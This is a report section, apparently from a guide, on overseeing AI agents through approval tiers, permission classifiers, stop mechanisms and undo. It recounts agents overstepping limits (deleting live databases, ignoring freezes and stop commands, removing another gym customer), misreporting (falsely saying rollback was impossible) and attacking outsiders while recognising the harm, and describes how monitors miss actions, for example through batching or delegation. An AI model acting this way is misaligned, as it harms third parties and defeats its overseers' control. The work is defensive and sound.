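The institute's later experiments make it doubtful that a clear instruction to leave outsiders alone, which nobody had given the agents, would have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model back into simulated versions of the test. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An instruction might still have reduced the number of attacks, but an agent that correctly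 identifies harm and then causes it anyway cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits. AISI (2026) drew the same conclusion for its tests, whose environments must now prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

The test conditions differ from ordinary use, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents do this. It does show that when an agent can reach the whole internet, the last people able to stop it may be those who never agreed to supervise it.

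### Which actions should wait?

No reviewer could keep up if every action were held for approval, so companies have to sort actions. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts them by impact and reversibility into three tiers: the agent proceeds, proceeds and notifies someone, or waits for approval. It helps to split impact into reach (how many people and systems an action affects) and sensitivity (how much harm the data or subject could do in the wrong hands).

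| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Sensitivity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List folders and dates | Changes nothing | None | Low | Proceed |
| Delete a scratch file the agent made in this run | No, but the agent can make it again | The agent's own work | Low | Proceed |
| Move 300 old drafts to the bin | Yes, until the bin is emptied | One team | Low | Proceed and notify |
| Give an outside partner access to a customer folder | Access yes, but not what the partner has read | Outside the company | High | Wait |
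| Shorten the time the bin keeps files | Yes, but other losses become permanent sooner | The whole account | Varies | Wait |
| Empty the bin | No | Everyone who used the files | Varies | Wait |

Sorting these actions by reversibility alone would misplace some of them. Deleting the scratch file is permanent but harmless. Someone can change the bin setting back in seconds, but by then the service may have destroyed files that people could otherwise have restored. An action that removes someone's ability to undo other actions therefore belongs in the top tier.

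The middle tier protects people only if

*time until someone reads the notice + time to undo the action < time during which it can be undone*

If notices go to an inbox that the administrator opens every Monday and the service keeps deleted files for 14 days, she has at least a week to restore them. If the service keeps them for only 24 hours, she will usually read the notice too late to restore them.

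The same tool can fall into any of the tiers, depending on what the agent uses it for, so the enforcement point has to check the details of a request as well as the name of the tool. The model should not choose the tier, because it could then get its own action through by labeling it low-risk. Any action the rules don't cover should wait. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same default for computer systems, which should refuse access unless someone has granted it.

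Having risk tiers doesn't ensure that anyone has decided where in the system an action stops. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 30 clearly distinguished between levels of risk, but only six made the placement of checkpoints clear. AWS does specify that the gateway should apply the tiers before the agent can act, though it recommends its own products for this.

AWS would show the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the run. People readily accept an agent's arguments, so the impact assessment should come from the receiving system's records and appear before the reasoning.

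### The gym's waiting list

An incident at an Australian gym shows why those records matter. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* retells an August 2026 ABC News report. A man called Andrew asked the AI agent that booked his gym classes whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling an entry. It removed the customer in first place, reported that it had "tested this", and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

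An approval prompt might not have helped Andrew. "Move Andrew up the waiting list" describes the goal but leaves out the other customer. A raw cancellation command would probably have identified the entry by a number, and "test whether cancellation works" sounds like a check that changes nothing. To decide properly, Andrew would have needed to read something like "removes another customer from the list; you cannot reverse this". Only the booking system could reliably supply the information that the entry belonged to another customer.

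Andrew also stood to gain from approving the cancellation, and the customer who would lose her place had no say. ASD (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on the case, recommends keeping a human in the loop, particularly where an agent deals with other people's services or may affect other users. That is sensible for Andrew, who controls only his own side. But the gym's software could have prevented the harm more reliably by blocking anyone, human or agent, from cancelling another person's entry.

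The account comes from Andrew himself, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it. It is better evidence of how people can miss a side effect of a reasonable request than of how often agents cause such side effects.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

Passi and Singh's goal-plan-execution gap helps explain why plans and single actions need separate approval. Reading a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal. An administrator who reads "delete every file unchanged for a year" in a plan may realise that she meant files nobody has *opened* for a year. She would be unlikely to notice the mistake from the 200th deletion command, because that command follows the plan correctly.

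Approving actions lets a person catch departures from the plan and problems that appear only during the run. Suppose the agent finds that some old files are locked and proposes to remove the locks. The plan didn't mention the locks because the agent found them only after writing it. This may be why, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, plan-centred supervision reduced the number of problematic actions but helped people less in stopping those that still occurred.

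Approving a plan also achieves little if the agent can still do something else. The harness can turn the approved plan into limits: these 12 folders, at most 41,000 files, moves to the bin only, until the end of the day. Commands within the limits go ahead, and anything beyond them waits for approval. The administrator then makes one considered decision about the limits and a few about exceptions, such as the locked files.

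These limits can't correct a mistake in the plan itself. If "export_old" is on the approved list, the agent will delete it without exceeding any limit. The plan has to show the storage service's information about each folder, because once the plan is approved, nothing in the harness will treat the deletion as unusual.

### Harmless steps and borrowed hands

In an earlier version of the clean-up, the administrator set the harness to ask her before running any command that would touch more than 500 files. An agent that works in batches of 400 can remove all 41,000 files in 103 commands without triggering the rule. The agent may not be trying to avoid her, since batches of a few hundred are an ordinary way to handle a large job.

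The remedy is to count files across the whole request and ask a person when the total passes 500. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the mesh can keep simple running totals of this kind, such as the number of tool calls an agent has used. Decisions that depend on a longer history, or on what several agents have done together, go to a separate coordinating component. That division is reasonable because a gateway would slow every request if it had to examine the full history first.

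Totals only work for harm that consists of many similar steps. The customer list reached an outside partner through two different steps, each done once. The system could label the shared folder as containing customer data when the list arrives. Sharing that folder with an outsider would then move from the middle tier to the top one. Somebody has to decide beforehand which data to label, so unexpected combinations will still get through.

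Agents can also delegate. An agent clearing 12 folders might start helpers to work on several at once. If it may start three helpers and each of those may start three more, one request can involve 13 agents, including the original. If each had a separate allowance of 500 files, together they could remove 6,500 files before anyone heard about it. The running total must therefore cover everything the agent and its helpers do for the administrator's request.

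A helper should receive only the permissions its task requires, and never more than the agent that started it has. Otherwise an agent that isn't allowed to delete files could get a helper to delete them. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that people specify in advance which kinds of helpers an agent may start, how many, how far those helpers may delegate and what they may access. In an example configuration for their prototype, the coordinating agent may start up to three helpers, and delegation may go at most two levels deep.

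A request from a helper agent is also harder to judge. For example, a request to delete 400 files may come from a helper that received only part of the task, with a summary written by another agent. The reviewer needs to see the administrator's original words, which agents passed the task along, and whether an earlier approval already covers the request. Approval for the main agent to tidy one folder shouldn't allow its helpers to tidy others.

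Such limits apply only to delegation that the system knows about. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The agents passed on the work through an outside website, so no limit on helpers would have covered this, but a gateway that held outgoing posts would have.

### What can continue while an action waits?

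If the reviewer goes to lunch for an hour, the agent doesn't have to stop everything. Suppose the 12 folders take two minutes each, and the storage service holds the deletion of "export_old" at the start of the run until she approves it. If the agent stops all work until she returns, the job takes 84 minutes. If it carries on with the other 11 folders, it finishes them after 22 minutes and needs only two more minutes once she returns and approves the last one, so the job takes 62 minutes.

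With most of the run still moving, she also has less reason to rush her answer.

Other work can safely continue if it doesn't need the result of the action awaiting review, doesn't change what the reviewer is deciding about, and doesn't prevent anything from being undone. Clearing another folder of drafts meets all three conditions. Cancelling the company's extra storage because the files will soon be gone fails the first, and moving new files into "export_old" fails the second.

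A reviewer's refusal has to block the effect of a command as well as the command itself. If the reviewer refuses to let the agent delete "export_old", the agent shouldn't be able to move the folder's contents elsewhere and delete them there. A hold on the files themselves, enforced by the storage service, prevents this more reliably than trying to recognise every command that would have the same result.

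If nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a deletion, the safe default is to refuse. Stopping an agent halfway through a job, such as moving a database to a new server, may do more damage than letting it continue. In that case, the person has to decide before the job begins.

### The clean-up, point by point

The company can now give its storage account a full set of points.

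| Place | Arrangement | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The administrator picks 12 folders. She leaves out contracts and accounts. | Files that nobody opens but the company must keep |
| Plan | She approves a list of the folders, with the storage service's record of which programs opened each one. | "export_old", which payroll opened three days ago |
| Harness | Moves to the bin go ahead for approved files, with a notice. Any other change waits. One total covers the agent and its helpers. | A thirteenth folder, or a helper that goes beyond its task |
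| Gateway and credentials | Only the gateway holds a key, which allows reading files and moving them to the bin. | A script that bypasses the harness and tries to delete files permanently |
| Receiving system | The service holds any request to remove a folder that a program has opened in the past 40 days. | "export_old" again, if she overlooked it in the plan |
| Before the final effect | The bin keeps files for 40 days. A person then approves emptying it, after seeing which programs have tried to open anything inside. | Files that turned out to be needed after all |

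The 40-day figure comes from payroll, which reads its folder once a month. If payroll runs on the first and the agent moves the folder to the bin on the second, nobody will notice until the next run, about 30 days later. The 14-day bin in the earlier examples would have destroyed the files by then. A bin protects against this kind of mistake only if it keeps files longer than the gap between uses.

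The arrangement requires an additional 26 days of storage, and someone has to connect the service's records to the plan display. The administrator needs ten minutes if she spends five on the plan, three on emptying the bin and one on each of two exceptions. Approving a run of 300 tool calls one by one, at 15 seconds each, would take her 75 minutes.

A program that reads its folder only once a year, for example to prepare a tax return, could still lose its files. It would have last opened the folder too long ago to trigger the hold, and the bin would be empty long before the program ran again. If the program last ran four months ago, the records beside the plan would show that, but the administrator would have to realise that it was due to run again in eight months.

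## Can automated checks do the routine reviewing?

In the clean-up arrangement above, the administrator makes four decisions, and software handles the rest of the 300 tool calls by applying limits that people set beforehand. This works only if the software can identify which calls to stop. It can use fixed rules, which check each call against an exact, written condition, or a classifier, a model that assesses whether each call should be allowed.

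### Fixed rules and classifiers

A fixed rule such as "refuse any deletion in the finance folder" gives the same answer every time, whatever the agent argues, and anyone can test it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that denies a command in Claude Code applies even if the user has switched off permission checks. An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker. The classifier treats it as a reason to block, but it can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle permissions, also supports having ordinary software enforce any denials that a program can check.

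But fixed rules ignore context. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. The command follows instructions stored in a project file, so its effects depend on the project. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A rule that checks only the command must treat both cases alike.

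A classifier can take more into account than a fixed rule. If the administrator writes "delete the old exports too, payroll has moved to the new system", it can let through a deletion that a fixed rule would block, but it can also misread her. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex gives up determinism for expressivity. They don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

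Companies can deny some commands outright and leave the rest to a classifier. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reserve outright denial for the most dangerous commands, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

People can also write rules in plain language for a model to apply. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this on synthetic tool calls. With one-sentence rules, one leading model caught 89.3% of hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised the catch rate to 98.2% and cut the interruptions to 4.8%. False alarms add up when many rules apply. If 23 rules each misfire independently on 2% of harmless actions, together they interrupt 37% of those actions. Beno's company makes a product of this kind, and real tool calls may be messier, but the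 result suggests that careful wording can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which far outperformed the paid testers at blocking dangerous commands, combines fixed rules with a classifier. An action takes the first of these routes that fits:

1. If it matches a rule that the user or company has written, the rule decides.
2. If it only reads or searches, or edits a file inside the project, it usually goes ahead. Users can review those edits later.
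3. Anything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as a standing rule that allows anything run through Python. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier.

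In the storage example, a rule would allow the agent to list the folders, while a bulk deletion would go to the filter. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code) and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The administrator's request was just as vague, so the classifier might stop the deletion of "export_old" without any information about payroll. It only has to detect that she never authorised the deletion, which takes less information than working out whether it is safe.

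The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, an agent that had convinced itself to delete something could persuade the classifier too, for example by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" the deletion. The software also removes the results of the agent's tool calls, because a web page or file that the agent read may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on the company's set of overreaching actions. When the classifier saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

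This protection has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is told to find a safer way to continue, so it usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to a person. The session limit catches an agent whose blocked actions are scattered among many allowed ones.

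That fallback works only when someone is present. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. By September, according to Anthropic, it blocked the action but let the agent keep working. Blocking the action still protects the files, but a company that runs agents overnight would need a separate alert to learn that an agent keeps attempting blocked actions.

### What the March results show

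Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions before recommending auto mode to users.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it removes false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. At the pace in the storage example, eight agents make 9,600 tool calls an hour. If Anthropic's rates held there, the filter alone would wrongly stop 816 of them. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each would have more than three hours of work every hour. Both stages together would wrongly stop 38, which would take her less than ten minutes to review, and the agent would resolve many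 of those without her.

In return, the miss rate on real overreaching actions more than doubled. That trade-off seems reasonable for work that people can undo, but poor for actions they can't, such as emptying the bin.

The 17% is also uncertain, because only about nine of 52 actions got through, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample wasn't random either, since Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a classifier to spot, the true miss rate is higher.

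In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For instance, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, not permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic found no wording of the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

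### Later tests and real sessions

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

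That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo had held back, so part of the improvement could come from fixing known cases. On the held-back attacks, which are better evidence, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, where agents rarely do anything so malicious. It gives no false alarm rate for the new version.

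Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded even without auto mode, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package that an agent installs during routine work.

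In the comparison closest to real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

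These percentages can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The grader was a model, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with it. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have appeared in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Nothing suggests that this happened, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out without the flagging rates.

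### What outside researchers found

Independent tests have produced much worse figures, mainly because they used harder cases. The stress test mentioned earlier, in which auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions, comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its requests were written to leave the target or the risk unclear. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because a fixed rule had already let them through. The classifier missed 70% of the overreaching actions that did reach it and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

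*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. OpenAI had reported that the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. The reviewer model had changed in the meantime, but the gap probably comes mainly from the different tests, so a miss rate means little without knowing what the checker was asked to catch.

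The failures occurred mainly because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. No checker can enforce a limit that nobody has stated, although a cautious one might stop and ask.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files the agent could touch, in which environment and for which project. On the same 132 actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell from as much as 42% to 3% or less. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which a busy user's instructions rarely are. Even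 so, an administrator would probably gain more from spending a minute writing "only drafts, only these 12 folders, nothing another program uses" than from a better classifier.

Replacing the checker with a more capable model from the same company didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the requests that reached the reasoning stage, and the software blocks an action when the checker gives no answer. On another set of tasks, the same change raised the number of harmless actions blocked from 23 of 224 to 134.

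Clear limits didn't remove every error. In one run, the Codex reviewer correctly classified certain actions as not properly authorised but still approved some of them, generally because the damage looked small or reversible. A company that wants absolute limits has to build them into the decision rule rather than let the reviewer weigh them against convenience.

### Should a checker see what an action does?

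The tests by Yang and colleagues also suggest a drawback to Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. A set of checkers missed 60% of wrongful cancellations when the limits were stated but the results were hidden, and 4% when the results were visible. But the tests did not cover the danger Anthropic wanted to avoid, which is hostile instructions planted in the results.

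One solution is for trusted software to collect the relevant facts and pass only those to the classifier. Claude Code already does this when a command could discard unsaved work, by checking for such work itself. For the storage account, the storage service could report which programs had opened each folder. That would give the classifier the fact that payroll uses "export_old" without exposing it to anything the agent or an attacker had written.

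Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed, and keeps the changes only if the model approves them. They tested it on projects whose tools secretly deleted or overwrote files, each paired with an identical-looking project whose tool was harmless. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode's design, though Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's models. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. The same reviewing model blocked 62% of them when it couldn't see the effects.

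Caper's developers ran this comparison themselves. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so it can't rehearse a real payment or take back an email. A rehearsal of the clean-up would show that 41,000 files will disappear, but not that payroll will fail at the start of next month.

### Should software do this job at all?

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that AI has to supervise AI, because people can't follow decisions made at machine speed. People should set the rules, decide when a system must stop or ask, and answer for the results. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance products, but his point about speed doesn't depend on his examples. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, eight agents would attempt about eight dangerous calls in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would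 let through six or seven, even if she had time to read every call. A classifier that missed 17% would let through one or two.

That is a strong case for using software to review routine calls. It doesn't show that software is good enough to review every call, because one or two misses a day may be far too many if each can destroy the payroll files.

Others object that review by software isn't human oversight. Members of the public had a version of this dispute in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website. Remy Wehrung suggested that automated monitors could check whether human oversight remained available and effective. Mototsugu Shiraki replied that software can verify that a person took a step, but can't supply that person's reasons if nobody recorded them. Whether automated review satisfies the law depends on the wording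 of each law.

If the purpose of oversight is to reduce harm, a classifier that blocks a wrongful deletion is useful, even if nobody calls that oversight. But it only applies limits people have already chosen. For example, it would have approved every refusal in the professor's correspondence, because the harm to students was visible only in the totals. If a company installs a classifier and then stops looking at what its agents do, nobody will notice when the rules need changing. The objection is right about that company, but it is much weaker against one where people still read the refusals and revise the rules.

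Willison takes a third view, that some agents shouldn't have dangerous access in the first place. The case for this gets stronger as agents do more, because even a low miss rate produces failures over enough attempts. If the agent's key allows permanent deletion, a wrong answer from the classifier can destroy the company's payroll records, whereas a key that only lets the agent move files to the bin limits the damage to a few minutes of restoring them.

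Tight limits take work to maintain and make agents less useful. Anthropic notes that in an isolated environment each new capability has to be configured, and that tasks which need the network break the isolation. Codex shows a workable compromise. Its agents work inside a sandbox, which limits what they can change and reach, and they need approval only to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer. The reviewer refused seven requests, three of which ended with a question to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer replaces the person who would have answered the request but doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

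### Shared blind spots

A company could add a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

*P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two classifiers' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, which is zero if the mistakes are unrelated. If each classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.9% of dangerous actions would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 8.0% would get past both.

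*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured that correlation in pairs of models from the same family as they judged whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families lowered it to 0.26, which would bring the 8.0% down to 6.6%. Keeping the higher correlation but choosing a second classifier that misses only 10% would instead bring the 8.0% down to 5.8%. In the experiment itself, mixing families barely changed how often both models accepted a false statement, slightly lowering the rate with one method of reading the models' judgements and slightly raising it with another. Judging statements isn't the same as judging agents' actions, but the result is a reason not to assume that a checker from another company is independent.

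*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In auto mode, one Claude model typically judges another. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one way for a mistake to spread, but it doesn't help if both models independently assume that an old folder is unused. Adding more classifiers also can't supply a restriction that nobody has stated. Fixed rules fail too, but in different ways, which is a good reason to apply a few rules before the classifier.

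### Who checks the checker?

At some point a person has to compare the checker's decisions with the right answers, because if a third model checked the second, somebody would still have to check the third. Testing the classifier on commands that the company already knows to be dangerous is much faster than reading a random sample of approved requests. If 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, only about one in 2,900 approved requests is a mistake, and a person who reads 200 of them has about a 7% chance of finding one. Even if the classifier approved every dangerous request, the chance would be only about 33%.

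The company also has to repeat the test. Anthropic can change the model behind auto mode from its own servers, so the classifier the company tested in June may not be the one reviewing its agents in September.

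## How can an agent be stopped or its actions undone?

Even a well-tested classifier lets some harmful actions through, and the company then has to stop the agent and repair the damage. Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database starts permanently deleting active customers, at 20 records a minute. Until somebody stops it,

*records lost = deletions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect*

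If the reviewer needs three minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, the company loses 60 records. If the database accepts only five deletions a minute from the agent, the company loses 15 in the same three minutes. The company can also postpone the deletions or prepare to reverse them.

| Mechanism | What happens | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | After three minutes, the harness holds further tool calls but keeps the agent's work so far. | 60 |
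| Full stop | After three minutes, the reviewer shuts the agent down. | 60 |
| Withdrawal of credentials | After three minutes, the database rejects the agent's key. | 60 |
| Rate limit | The database accepts five deletions a minute. | 15 |
| Automatic halt | The database refuses all deletions after the tenth. | 10 |
| Delayed execution | The database hides each record at once but erases it a week later. | None, if someone objects within the week |
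| Trial run | The agent works on a copy, and a person checks the changes before they reach the real database. | None, if the person spots the mistake |
| Snapshot | The reviewer restores the database as it stood before the run. | None, but other people's later changes may go |
| Compensating action | Staff rebuild the records from invoices and emails. | Those that staff can't rebuild |

### Stopping an agent that is already running

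Sixty records are lost here whether the reviewer pauses the agent, stops it fully or withdraws its credentials, because each of these begins only when the reviewer reacts. The three differ in how much they stop and in how much disruption they cause if used by mistake. A needless pause delays the work by a few minutes, so the reviewer has little reason to hesitate. A full stop discards unfinished work, and it reaches helper agents and scheduled tasks only if someone has built it to. Software that automatically restarts crashed programs may also restart the agent after a full stop.

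Withdrawing the agent's credentials takes effect at the database, so it also blocks a second copy of the agent or a script the agent left running elsewhere. It blocks every other program that uses the same credentials too, which is a good reason to give each agent its own. Some services keep accepting temporary credentials until they expire, and the reviewer should know beforehand how long that takes.

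A stop command is unreliable if the agent itself has to carry it out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. By her account, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost her instruction when the software condensed a long conversation, and it carried on despite repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and end it there. A remote switch that ended the program without going through the model would have worked from her phone.

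Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. An agent that merges duplicate customer records might delete both old records before it writes the new one, and a stop between those steps loses the customer's data. A database can prevent this by treating the steps as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. But an ordinary transaction can't span a database, a bank and an email account. For work across several systems, the builder has to mark the points where the agent can halt in what the AI Act calls "a safe state". The reviewer then needs to be able to stop the agent either immediately or at the next such point.

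### Limits that work before anyone notices

Some agents do damage too fast for a person to stop them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code made the deletions. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a reviewer who needed three minutes would have been too late. A limit of 500 deletions would have stopped the agent after just over one second.

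Limits also slow legitimate work. If the customer database contains 600 obsolete records, deleting them takes 30 minutes at 20 a minute and two hours at five a minute. A halt after every tenth deletion would interrupt the job about 60 times. Someone who knows the expected total can set the halt just above it, say at 650, but that wouldn't stop a run that deletes the wrong 600 records.

Spending limits are easier to set because the costs of different actions can be added together. An agent with a budget of 1,000 euros a day can't spend more than that on refunds, hotel bookings and advertising combined, even if nobody checks until the next morning.

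### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building with it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The freeze evidently did not prevent the agent from running the commands, and no other control stopped the deletion partway.

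The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Accounts differ on who used it. Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software, says that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, performed the rollback and got his data back. An article reposted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, Lemkin would have given up on recoverable data if he had believed the agent. People should check with the service that holds the backups to find out what they can restore.

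SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, along with better rollback. The separation is probably the more valuable change, because an agent with access only to the development database can't damage live data, so none has to be recovered.

A case from April 2026 is better documented because both the customer, PocketOS, and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's live database and the backups attached to it with a single request, in nine seconds.

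In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains what happened at Railway, the hosting company. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found a key on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. It used the key to send a deletion request directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. Users who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API erased it immediately. In a support thread from around the same time, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard.

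Nothing stopped the deletion once the agent had sent the request. A limit of five deletions a minute would not have stopped it either, because the agent made only one. Railway eventually recovered all the data, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours as well, and delays the deletion of backups.

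That delay gives people two days to respond to the same request, instead of no time at all. It helps most if the database becomes unavailable immediately, because users then complain within minutes. If the database stays in use until the delay ends, complaints start only when the data is already lost.

Recovery also depends on keeping a copy that the agent can't delete. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not the customer has set up backups. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that the agent couldn't access.

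Trial runs need the same separation. Cross adds that the developer in the 48,000-file case had told the agent to modify only a test copy. The agent misread where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows folder that leads to another location. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the original files, that misreading would have produced an error message.

### What an undo can and can't restore

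Having a backup is only part of being able to undo something. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever performs the undo already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third condition is the one that backups can't meet. If an agent emails a customer list to a competitor, the company still has the list, but restoring a backup can't make it secret again.

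Restoring the earlier state can also destroy work that people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. One standard undo command in Git, the system many programmers use to track changes, removed the colleague's later change from the current version and left the agent's in place.

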